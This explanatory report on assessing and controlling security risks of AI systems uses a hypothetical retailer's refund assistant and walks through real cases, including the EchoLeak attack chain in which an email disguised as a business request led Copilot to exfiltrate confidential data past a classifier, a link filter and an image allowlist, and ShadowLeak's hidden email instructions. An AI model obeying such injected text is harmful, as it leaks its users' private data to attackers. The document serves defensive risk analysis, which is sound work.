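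1. The attacker emailed an employee. Microsoft had a classifier to block emails that looked like prompt injection, so the attacker worded the instructions as an ordinary business request to a human reader.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question, and Copilot's search component retrieved the email along with internal documents.
3. Following the email, Copilot put confidential data into a web address in its answer. A filter removed most outside links from answers, but it missed a less common notation that puts the address on a separate line.
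4. The address was marked as an image, and the program that displayed the answer loaded images automatically. The employee didn't have to click anything.
5. Microsoft allowed images only from approved sites. The attacker therefore sent the request through a Microsoft Teams preview service, which was on the approved list and would fetch any address. The data then appeared in the attacker's server log.

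Of the three safeguards that failed, only the classifier was specific to AI. The link filter and the list of approved sites are ordinary web security measures, and a web developer could have found the gaps in both without knowing anything about language models.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and it published an advisory on 11 June. According to Reddy and Gujral, recent changes to Copilot strip images and the unusual links from outside content. These changes block some ways of sending data out of the system, but they don't stop the model from treating a sentence in an email as an instruction.

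Microsoft and NIST rated the flaw's severity differently on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists a 9.3 ("critical") from Microsoft and a 7.5 ("high") from NIST's National Vulnerability Database. Both judged that the attack is easy and needs no privileges or action by the user. Microsoft scored it higher because it judged that the damage could spread beyond the flawed component and that the attack could slightly affect integrity in addition to confidentiality. NIST's analysts judged that it would do neither.

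Neither score measures how often anyone used the flaw. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft reported no exploitation outside the research. CISA also recorded the exploitation status as "none" three days after the advisory, so no customer losses are known.

The same record includes a score from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a statistical model that estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a listed flaw within 30 days. On 16 November 2026, EchoLeak's score was about 7%, higher than the scores of about 94% of listed flaws. That score doesn't measure the retailer's chance of losing data, because Microsoft had fixed the flaw 18 months earlier. Copilot runs only on Microsoft's servers, so no customer can still have the old version.

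People also dispute how new EchoLeak was. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of someone weaponising prompt injection to take data from an AI system in commercial use, although researchers carried it out. Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", considered it an extended variant of attacks already demonstrated against a dozen products. Each product had access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. Willison's description is more useful for a threat model because the retailer's assistant has all three: it opens order records, reads strangers' emails and sends replies.

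### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Binance published its own account five days later. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, and EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) summarise it:

| Date | What the attackers did | How |
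|---|---|---|
| June | Infected the computer of an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets | A tampered installer for a developer tool |
| September | Infected a second engineer's computer | A fake recruiter, interviews, and a coding test that contained malware |
| 20 October | Reached the computers of two wallet developers | The infected computer and an internal AI tool |
| 29 October | Ran a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers | Stolen credentials |

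On one wallet developer's device, the attackers found a token that let its holder deploy software on Binance's systems. On the day of the theft, they drained 233 million units of the currency XRP from five internet-connected wallets in four minutes, then took bitcoin and other currencies. *Binance*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, adds that they were still moving money out nearly four hours after the first transfer. By early November, Binance and others had frozen or blocked about $2.85 billion. Binance promised to cover customers' losses, and its estimate of the total losses is preliminary.

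The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, for the Binance theft (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denies the accusation.

AI's role in the attack is also disputed. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the attack was new because of the victim's AI, not the attackers'. Segal lists the other steps as a poisoned installation tool, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software, and adds, "None of it required a model." Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, responded to the theft by saying that AI is making hacking "so much easier", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). That may be true in general, but in that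 remark Zhao doesn't identify a step in this attack that needed AI. Segal's account fits the published timeline better. Cybore sells software that detects suspicious activity in video calls, so Segal has a commercial interest in drawing attention to fake interviews, but little in claiming that the attackers didn't need AI.

In the June step, the engineer was looking for an AI coding product, clicked a malicious advertisement and got a fake copy of Homebrew, an ordinary installation tool. AI was only the bait in that step, and a fake advertisement for a spreadsheet could have worked as well. Landymore (2026), in *Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, nonetheless blames AI-assisted programming.

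The step on 20 October is much harder to judge. EconoTimes and Constantin report that the attackers used the AI tool together with the infected computer, but not what the attackers asked the tool to do. They may have typed ordinary requests while posing as the engineer whose computer they controlled, in which case the tool worked as designed and its permissions were the weakness. Or they may have used prompt injection to make the tool exceed its permissions, which would be a weakness specific to language models. Binance has since rebuilt its internal AI tools, which would make sense in either case.

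Binance's co-chief executive, Yi He, favours the explanation about permissions, saying the theft may be connected with overly broad access rights that Binance granted when it introduced the tools (InternetUA, *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ*, 2026). Investigators hadn't established the final technical cause by the end of November.

The case adds a row to the retailer's threat model. So far, the only attacker it listed who could type requests to the refund assistant was a dishonest employee. An outsider who infects a clerk's laptop can also type requests, and can use every permission the assistant has.

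### The dispute over distillation

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by collecting their answers. The six are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies' advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the companies have collected billions of tokens across millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

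The agencies mostly describe ways of buying access. The American developers restrict service by region, so the companies sent requests through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. When a supplier blocked one route, software switched to another. The companies collected models' written reasoning as well as their final answers, and checked the quality of what they received in case a supplier was deliberately giving them worse answers.

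Nobody took any weights, but if the accusation is right, the American companies lost part of their lead over competitors who didn't pay for the research. The agencies give no figure for that loss.

China doesn't accept that this was an attack. Reuters (2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, reported that Chinese officials in talks in July defended distillation as a standard technique. The agencies also call distillation "a legitimate and useful technique" in research, but they object to the scale, the concealment and the breach of the suppliers' terms of use. The dispute is therefore more about which rules apply than about what happened.

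Sources also disagree about how much the copying mattered. The agencies call it the core of the companies' development strategy. One unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several. The agencies infer its importance from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak evidence because a company can collect a lot of data and gain little from it. A convincing test would be to train the same model with and without the copied answers.

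The volume of copied answers doesn't settle the question either. A few billion tokens is a small share of even the 260 billion that Souly and colleagues used to train their 13-billion-weight model. But developers use copied answers mainly in later training, where a few well-chosen examples can change a model's abilities considerably.

Some details in the advisory also need correcting or explaining. It says DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after the first versions of R1 and V3, so these models could have contributed only to later versions. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI releases for free. These errors don't refute the central accusation, but they are a reason not to treat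 every line of the advisory as established.

The agencies advise suppliers to watch for new accounts that immediately use the maximum allowance, and to subtly worsen the answers they give to suspected copiers. The retailer isn't a target here, but if it opened an account in November and sent through its whole Christmas backlog, a supplier might mistake it for a copier, and it could get worse answers.

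### What the lists count

CVE lists flaws, not attacks. One CVE number can refer to a flaw that criminals used against thousands of companies or to one that only its discoverers ever tried. CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities is closer to what the retailer wants, but it records only that someone has exploited a flaw, not how many times.

The CVE list also covers attacks on AI systems poorly. EchoLeak has a CVE number because it was a flaw in a product that many organisations use, although nobody is known to have lost anything from it. Yi He attributes the $6.3 billion Binance theft to an overly broad permission in an internal tool, which wouldn't normally get a CVE number, so the theft may not appear in the list. Distillation doesn't need a flaw at all, since the model answers questions as its developer intended.

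Incident databases start from reported harm instead. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news about harm and potential harm from AI. AI writes the summaries, and the OECD asks readers not to treat them as its official views. Several entries from 2026 concern cryptocurrency:

- OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026) covers thefts of more than $600 million and classifies them as an AI incident because the attackers used AI, for example to fake voices and faces.
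- OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026) concerns Coinkite, a Canadian company that used AI to check the software in its bitcoin wallets. The AI missed a flaw, and thieves later exploited it.
- OECD's *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026) describes AI as a defender's tool that stopped 22.9 million scam and phishing attempts in 15 months.
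- OECD's *Trust Wallet Launches AI Agent Kit for Autonomous Crypto Transactions* (2026) records the launch of a product that could cause harm in future.

None of these entries describes an attack on an AI system. The monitor has a wider purpose, so the retailer can't use the number of entries to estimate how often people attack assistants like its own. Someone would have to read each entry and sort it by the role AI played. Even then, the Binance theft would be hard to classify. Most of its steps were ordinary, but if it counts as an attack on AI, it could account for nearly all the money lost in such attacks.

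Many attacks never appear on any list of incidents, partly because victims can't always see them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) discusses ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that OpenAI fixed in August 2025. Hidden text in an email could make the agent search the user's inbox and send what it found to an attacker's website. OpenAI's servers sent the request, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have shown nothing. There is no public evidence of victims, but customers would have had little chance of finding any.

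People who do notice an attack may not report it. Segal points out that an engineer who ran a malicious coding test on a company laptop can't report it without admitting to having looked for another job. Companies also have reason to avoid embarrassment. Binance had little choice but to disclose, because transfers on most blockchains are public and billions of dollars had moved.

Suppose ten successful attacks on email assistants become public in a year. If victims notice half of all successful attacks and publish a fifth of those, the true number is 10/(0.5 × 0.2), or 100. If they notice 5% and publish a tenth of those, it is 2,000. Both pairs of rates are plausible guesses, and nobody has measured the real ones.

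Publicity can also make attacks seem more common than they are. Security companies gain customers by finding and naming flaws, so a demonstration like EchoLeak can get more attention than a small fraud that cost someone money. News about AI also attracts readers, which encourages headlines that overstate AI's role in an attack.

A count of failed attempts would help show how often people try to attack. Binance says it stopped 57 suspected threats linked to North Korea in 2026. It can count only the threats it detected, so this figure doesn't mean that one attack in 58 succeeds. Binance also detected the June infection, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but by then the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallet team.

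### Whether attackers use researchers' methods

Even a complete list of attacks might contain few of the methods common in the research literature, as Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022). A white-box evasion attack computes a gradient, which measures how much each part of an input affects the model's loss. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), the group, which included people from industry and universities, couldn't identify a real attacker who had computed one.

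The likely reason is that gradient-based attacks take far more effort than simple changes made blindly. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) describes the obstacles to attacking detectors that watch a network for intruders. An outsider doesn't have the detector's weights and normally can't query it. The detector's measurements also depend on one another, so an attacker who changes the size of a message changes its timing as well. The paper supports Apruzzese and colleagues with reasoning about how these systems work, but it repeats their finding about real attackers without adding a new survey.

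The argument fits well with the phishing pages in NIST's catalogue, whose makers cropped and blurred images. It also fits the Binance theft, in which attackers had months to prepare but relied mainly on fake interviews and stolen credentials.

However, attackers can use the same idea without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker might instead search by random trial and error, which needs no access to the weights. The absence of known cases is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because a malicious file that passes a detector raises no alarm, and an investigator who finds it later can't easily tell whether its author used gradients, random search or luck.

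The distillation campaigns are the clearest evidence from 2026 against the broad version of the argument, that real attackers ignore the attacks researchers study. Researchers had studied model extraction long before the agencies made their accusation, and if the agencies are right, companies have now done it on an industrial scale. But the companies reportedly did it by buying answers and training on them. Nobody has accused them of solving equations for the weights, the method Carlini and colleagues used to recover the last layer of two OpenAI models. The advisory also includes a small case of prompt injection outside the laboratory, in which MiniMax allegedly tried to convince Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, that it was a MiniMax product.

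Apruzzese and colleagues are therefore probably right about the most mathematical attacks, and the retailer should give their argument weight when it considers its damage checker. Few customers will calculate changes to individual pixels when they can photograph someone else's broken vase. The argument applies poorly to the email assistant, because an indirect prompt injection requires no weights, gradients or special software. A dishonest customer who reads about one in the news can try it the same evening by sending an email.

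## Estimating and ranking the risks

The retailer can't deal with every possible attack at once, so it has to rank them. The usual method is to estimate how likely each attack is to succeed and how much harm it would do, then multiply the two.

### Words or money

Many organisations rate likelihood and impact in words, such as "low", "moderate" and "high", and read the combined rating off a grid. This is quick, and people who know the business but not statistics can take part. It also works for harms that are hard to price, such as a stranger learning where a customer lives.

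However, one box on the grid can hold very different risks. Suppose the retailer calls a likelihood "high" if it expects the event more than once a year, and an impact "moderate" if the event costs between $10,000 and $100,000. An event that happens twice a year at $10,000 each time gets the same rating as one that happens 20 times a year at $90,000 each time, although the first costs $20,000 a year and the second costs $1.8 million. Numbering the levels from 1 to 5 and multiplying the numbers, as some teams do, doesn't solve the problem, because an event at level 4 isn't necessarily twice as likely as one at level 2.

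The alternative is to estimate an expected annual loss:

*expected annual loss = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × loss per success*

If the retailer estimates a risk in money, it can compare the estimate with the price of a control or with its losses from stolen parcels. Different people can also check different parts of the estimate. The security team looks for attempts in the logs, testers measure the success rate, and finance works out the loss from what the assistant's account can do. But a figure such as $41,300 looks like a measurement even when part of it is a guess, and nobody has measured how often people attack email assistants.

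A sensible compromise is to sort the full list of risks using words such as "high" or "low", and to estimate amounts of money only for the top few risks and for choices between controls. The retailer should still define each word as a range of numbers, so that two people who write "high" mean the same thing.

### The refund assistant in figures

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the assistant reads 200,000 emails a year, and 1 in 10,000, or 20 a year, contains hidden instructions meant to obtain improper refunds. If 5% of these attempts succeed, the retailer should expect one success a year. Each success costs $40,000, because the assistant can refund many orders to the attacker's card before anyone notices. The expected annual loss is $40,000.

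Most years won't match that average. The chance that at least one attack succeeds in a given year is 64%, so the retailer loses nothing in about one year in three. In about one year in thirteen, three or more attacks succeed and the retailer loses at least $120,000.

The retailer is considering two controls. A filter that blocks suspicious emails would cut the success rate to 1%. A refund cap in the payment system would stop the assistant from paying out more than $2,000 in response to one email.

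| Controls | Expected successes | Chance of at least one | Loss per success | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 64% | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Filter | 0.2 | 18% | $40,000 | $8,000 |
| Refund cap | 1 | 64% | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Both | 0.2 | 18% | $2,000 | $400 |

With only the cap, the retailer still expects one successful attack a year, but it loses a quarter as much as it would with only the filter. Halving any of the formula's three parts halves the result, so the formula doesn't favour limiting the impact. The cap does better here because it divides the loss by 20, while the filter divides it by 5.

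The better reason to prefer the cap is that the retailer can be more certain it will work. The filter's 1% comes from a test against known attacks, and an attacker can reword an email until it passes. The cap is a rule in ordinary software, and no wording in an email can change it. If the filter stopped working, a retailer with both controls would expect to lose $2,000 a year, compared with $40,000 for one with only the filter. OWASP's contributors also seem to be giving more weight to limiting what these systems can do. Their 2026 list of risks for language model applications ranks excessive agency third, up from sixth, according to *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026).

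Even with the cap, someone who finds an email that works can send it again, although each repeat gives staff another chance to notice. The cap also doesn't stop the assistant from revealing customers' addresses.

The weakest figure in the example is the number of attempts. If the true share of hostile emails could be anything from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the expected loss without controls could be anything from $4,000 to $400,000. But the cap divides the loss by 20 at either end of that range, so the retailer may be able to decide on it without settling the question. The uncertainty matters more when the retailer ranks this risk against others:

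| Risk | Attempts a year | Success rate | Loss per success | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An email makes the assistant pay improper refunds | 20 | 5% | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| A customer sends a photo of someone else's broken item | 500 | 30% | $60 | $9,000 |
| An email makes the assistant reveal customers' addresses | 4 | 5% | $30,000 | $6,000 |
| A seller's product description blocks valid refunds | 2 | 10% | $10,000 | $2,000 |
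| A clerk obtains refunds for a friend | 1 | 50% | $3,000 | $1,500 |

Adding the cap changes the ranking, because improper refunds by email fall to $2,000 and borrowed photos move to the top. The filter would lower two of these risks, because hidden instructions cause both the improper refunds and the leaked addresses. If it worked equally well on both, it would save $36,800 a year, nearly as much as the cap's $38,000. An organisation that judged each control against a single risk would underestimate the filter's value.

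### What repeated attempts do to a small probability

The 64% and 18% come from a general formula. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attack has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attacks succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A system that stops 99% of attacks will therefore probably fail at least once against someone who can send 100 emails.

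Published test results often give only *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, for example, lists a 1.4% chance that one attempt breaks GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons. The chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.014)^20, or about 25%.

Real attempts are rarely independent, however. Adaptive attackers learn from each failure, so *p* rises and the formula underestimates their chance of success. If *p* starts at 1% and grows by a tenth of a percentage point with every try, the chance of at least one success in 20 tries is about 33%, compared with 18% if the attacker learns nothing.

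The formula can also overestimate the chance of success if attempts tend to succeed or fail together. In February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, at least one in 200 would almost certainly have succeeded, but the measured rate was 78.6%. This is probably because nearly every attempt failed in some test scenarios, while attempts in others succeeded easily.

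Suppose one fraud group sends the retailer all 20 hostile emails, copied from a single template, so that either all of them work on the assistant or none do. If the template has a 5% chance of working, the expected loss is still $40,000 a year, but the retailer loses nothing in 95% of years and $800,000 in the other 5%. A business that could absorb $40,000 every year might not survive losing $800,000 in one. The refund cap would limit the loss in a bad year to $40,000.

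Failures can also persist from one model to the next. FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, reports in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that a public jailbreak written for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor worked unchanged on the new model.

The number of attempts also depends on what attackers stand to gain. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably. This measure is useful for thinking about likelihood because a group that can steal $40,000 with one email will pay for far more tries than one that can steal at most $2,000. The refund cap may therefore reduce the number of attacks as well as the loss from each one, though the example doesn't include that benefit.

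### What a CVSS score measures

Security teams often rank ordinary software flaws by CVSS, the severity scoring system under which Microsoft and NIST gave EchoLeak different scores. An analyst answers a fixed set of questions about whether an attacker can reach the flaw over the internet, how complex the attack is, whether it needs a login or another person's cooperation, and how badly it would damage confidentiality, integrity and availability. In version 4.0, the analyst rates damage to the flawed system separately from damage to other systems that the attack could reach. The answers produce a base score from 0 to 10. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) lists scores up to 3.9 as low, 4.0 to 6.9 as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high, and 9.0 or more as critical.

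The base score in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) describes how severe a flaw is in general. It leaves out how many people will try to exploit the flaw and how much a particular organisation would lose. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains the system, warns in its *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) against using base scores alone. Analysts can add information about current threats and their own environment, but if they leave those fields empty, the system uses default values and the result still looks complete.

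CVSS works well enough for many flaws in AI systems. The 2023 MLflow flaw, which let outsiders read files on a server, was an ordinary software flaw and posed no special difficulty for scoring. Intigriti's *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security* calls CVSS the right tool for many AI security findings but argues that AI safety needs something more specific to each customer.

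The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) suits flaws in a model's behaviour less well than conventional software flaws. It has no field for a success rate, so a prompt injection that works half the time can get the same score as one that works once in a thousand tries. The damage also depends mostly on what the operator lets the model do. A weakness that is a nuisance in an assistant that drafts replies is expensive if the assistant can pay refunds.

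Researchers who used CVSS 3.1 to score threats to language models ran into related problems. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), which assesses healthcare systems, notes that CVSS 3.1 can't directly represent floods of prompts that run up a bill or agents stuck in loops of tool requests. The researchers had to approximate these with questions meant for other flaws, so quite different attacks ended up with similar scores. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) used the same inputs for most forms of jailbreak, and many threats shared one severity level. It also applied OWASP's older risk rating method, which usually gave a higher level than CVSS. The newer CVSS questions about other affected systems should help with agents, but they don't supply a success rate.

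An organisation might ask a language model to assign the scores, but it should check the results. *Narratives Mislead* tested this kind of scoring on real bug reports and found that the models tend to err in particular directions, so averaging many scores won't cancel the errors out.

### Scores designed for AI

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from a CVSS 4.0 base score and raises it according to what the agent can do. OWASP defines it like this:

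uplift = (10 − *B*) × (*F*/10) × *T*

AIVSS = (*B* + uplift) × *M*

- *B* is the CVSS base score.
- *F* is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. They include acting without human approval, having powerful tools, remembering earlier sessions and working with other agents.
- *T* is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an attack, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical.
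- *M* is 1 with weak or no protection, 0.83 with partial protection and 0.67 with strong, tested protection.

Suppose an injection flaw in the refund assistant has a base score of 6.0. The assistant gets 1 each for autonomy, tools, control through natural language and unpredictability. It gets 0.5 each for its use of context and for incomplete logs, so *F* is 5. With a demonstrated attack, the uplift is 4 × 0.5 × 0.97, or 1.94, and the final score is 7.9, in the high band.

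The most useful advice in AIVSS is about scores that come mostly from the uplift. For these, OWASP recommends prioritizing limits on the agent's autonomy, tools or memory over patching the underlying flaw. In one of its worked examples, an attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goal over a long conversation, which scores only 2.1 under CVSS but 7.1 under AIVSS. That "high" rating seems generous, because the assistant has no external tools and the main harm is inaccurate answers.

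OWASP warns that the scores give only an order, and that users shouldn't average them or read meaning into differences within a band. AIVSS therefore doesn't separate risks very well. Of the ten worked examples, seven are critical and three are high. A flaw with strong protection can score at most 6.7, so it is always medium or lower. If the retailer records the refund cap as strong protection and the filter as partial, its flaw scores 5.3 with the cap and 6.6 with the filter. Both scores are medium, although the expected loss is $2,000 with the cap and $8,000 with the filter.

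The numbers in the formula also lack supporting data. OWASP describes the 0.67 as a provisional value that the designers agreed on, and wants to adjust it once organisations report how well their protections work. The latest version of the system appears to be 0.8, which came out on 19 March, according to Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026). *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (AppSec Adventures, November 2025) reported that version 1.0 was due in 2026. For now the retailer could use the ten factors as a checklist and rank the risks by its own loss estimates.

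In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

A jailbreak's severity score depends on what other tools can find at the time. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but the same output scores zero today because every scanner detects it.

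Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the scale. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, proposed a similar rating system in November. These scales help developers and governments discuss how dangerous a jailbreak is to the world. They don't help the retailer much, because an email that obtains an improper refund may give the attacker no hacking ability.

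### Who may accept the remaining risk

With both controls in place, the retailer still expects to lose $400 a year. Whoever decides whether to accept that loss should be accountable for it and have the power to switch the assistant off. The assistant's programmers can explain the estimate, but they have an interest in seeing the assistant launched. In US federal agencies, a senior official formally accepts the risk before a system goes into use.

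OWASP suggests that a committee of security, privacy and engineering staff classify each agent as high, moderate or low risk. High-risk agents then go to a board of senior managers or a release committee before launch. A retailer with one assistant has little need for two committees. It could instead let the head of customer service accept expected losses of up to $5,000 a year and refer anything larger to the finance director. It should also limit the worst plausible loss, because losses could far exceed the average in a year when one attack template works 20 times.

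ETSI requires system operators who use a poorly documented or secured model or component to justify the choice in writing, for instance by explaining that no other supplier exists. They must also assess the risk, add controls to reduce it and share the justification with users. Operators must also tell users about any threat that a developer reports but can't resolve. At the retailer, the clerks should therefore know that a customer's email can contain instructions to the assistant.

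A record of the decision could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Hidden instructions in an email make the assistant pay improper refunds |
| Controls | Cap of $2,000 per email; email filter |
| Expected annual loss | $400, or $2,000 if the filter fails |
| Worst plausible case | One template works 20 times: $40,000 |
| Weakest evidence | Number of attempts, which is a guess |
| Accepted by | Finance director |
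| Valid until | 30 June 2027, or earlier if the model, tools, permissions or cap change, or if the logs show more than 20 attempts in a year |

The expiry conditions matter because an acceptance covers only the system the finance director was told about. If a programmer later raises the cap to $10,000 to save staff time, the worst case becomes $200,000, and the finance director has to decide again.

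## Choosing controls

The retailer chose its refund cap and email filter by considering one risk at a time. That method misses controls that nobody involved thinks of, such as keeping a clean copy of the damage checker in case someone corrupts its training photos. Published lists help identify such controls. An organisation can adapt a general catalogue of security controls to AI, which is NIST's approach, or follow a shorter list of duties written for AI, which is ETSI's.

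### From a catalogue to an overlay

NIST's catalogue of controls, Special Publication (SP) 800-53, covers everything from passwords to power cables. Each control has a code. AC-06, for example, belongs to the access control family and requires an organisation to give people and programs only the access they need for their tasks. A number in brackets marks an enhancement, which strengthens a base control. SC-07 requires a guarded boundary around a system, and SC-07(10) adds measures to stop anyone from taking data out across that boundary.

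A companion volume, SP 800-53B, contains baseline sets of controls for systems of low, moderate and high impact. "Moderate" means that a breach could do serious, but not severe or catastrophic, harm. An overlay can add, change or remove controls in one of these baselines and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open, such as how often to scan for flaws. US agencies already have overlays for industrial equipment and high-performance computers. For AI, NIST decided to write several overlays instead of a general one, because it saw more need for practical guidance on particular types of system. NIST doesn't require anyone to use them.

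Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025), in *NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Project*, describe a method with four steps. At the retailer, it could work like this for the damage checker:

1. Describe the use case. The retailer runs its own image model and retrains it every month on customers' photos.
2. Assess the risks. One is model poisoning, in which someone corrupts the checker so that it accepts photos of intact goods.
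3. Choose and tailor controls. For model poisoning, Pillitteri and Vassilev name eleven candidates and leave the list open. Least privilege limits who can replace the file of weights, for instance, and an integrity check reveals whether anyone has.
4. Look for gaps. The retailer compares the list with the controls it already has. It might find that its integrity checks cover the programs on staff laptops but not the checker's weights.

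The last step is easy to skip, because a control can exist in an organisation without covering the AI system. Pillitteri and Vassilev point out that organisations don't apply every control to every component.

They also expect controls for AI to be largely similar to those for any software. Pillitteri, who manages NIST's security engineering and risk management group, told a conference in May 2026, "It's not a rip and replace", according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026).

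### The outline for predictive AI

In January 2026, NIST (2026) released an annotated outline of its overlay for predictive AI, meaning models that forecast or classify. The outline is the most detailed example so far of what an overlay will contain. The overlay will apply to the damage checker, but most of the email assistant's risks fall outside it.

NIST assumes that the organisation already has a security programme, that the AI system is of moderate impact, and that the organisation has put the whole moderate baseline in place. Its overlay for predictive AI lists only the controls that need to be added to that baseline or adapted. The overlay may include an enhancement without its base control, because NIST assumes the underlying computer system already has the base control.

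NIST wasn't sure about the moderate baseline and asked for alternatives. At a workshop that month, it asked participants whether the baseline adequately captures the risks of AI systems and whether it might miss new ones, according to slides from NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026). By May, the list of assumptions in NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) no longer mentioned the moderate baseline. It required only that an organisation know SP 800-53 and have selected and implemented its own controls. NIST may therefore have loosened the requirement, but this won't be clear until there is a full draft.

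The outline covers two use cases. In one, a model reads data from sensors on machinery, predicts failures and orders maintenance. In the other, a model scans job applicants' CVs, predicts who will succeed and does the first round of screening. Each case covers both self-hosted models and models hosted by another company. The two cases differ mainly in who controls the input. Sensor readings come from the organisation's own equipment, whereas anyone can send in a CV.

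Both models also learn from results, the maintenance model from the repairs that machines turned out to need and the recruitment model from interviews and hires. This helps accuracy, but it gives an attacker a way to influence later versions, as the retailer's monthly retraining does.

None of the outline's eleven sample entries mentions sensors or CVs, so a reader who runs a recruitment model has to work out without guidance which controls matter more when strangers write the input.

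### Least privilege in full

The outline's entry for AC-06 shows how an overlay works:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Control | AC-06, least privilege |
| In the moderate baseline? | Yes |
| Stage of life | Continuous |
| Assumption | The organisation's general system for managing identities and access may cover the AI system |
| Changes to the requirement | None |
| Added discussion | Give users, services, models and pipelines the minimum access they need; consider a separate identity for each pipeline and service; limit each service account to particular datasets, model files and computers |
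| Related attacks | NISTAML.011 and NISTAML.013, which are forms of model poisoning and data poisoning |

A pipeline is the software that collects data, trains a model and puts it into use. Suppose the retailer's monthly retraining pipeline runs under an administrator's account, which the data team also uses for other work. The account can read every customer's order and overwrite any file. An attacker who gets its password can replace the training photos, the weights or both, and the logs will show only the shared account.

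Following the entry, the retailer would create separate accounts for retraining and for the service that answers queries. The retraining account can read the labelled photos and write a new version of the checker. The query service's account can only read the finished weights, so someone who breaks into that service can't change the model. NIST also expects access needs to change over the model's life, so the retailer should remove the retraining account's access to the photos if it stops retraining.

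All this is ordinary advice about accounts, applied to parts that a standard inventory doesn't include. It is only advice, because NIST has not changed the wording of the AC-06 requirement. The AI material is in the discussion, where NIST suggests that organisations "consider" separate identities.

### What eleven sample controls say about AI security

NIST drafted eleven entries as examples. Five of the controls are already in the moderate baseline and six aren't:

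| Control | In the baseline? | What NIST adds for predictive AI |
|---|---|---|
| AC-06, least privilege | Yes | Covers models and pipelines as well as people |
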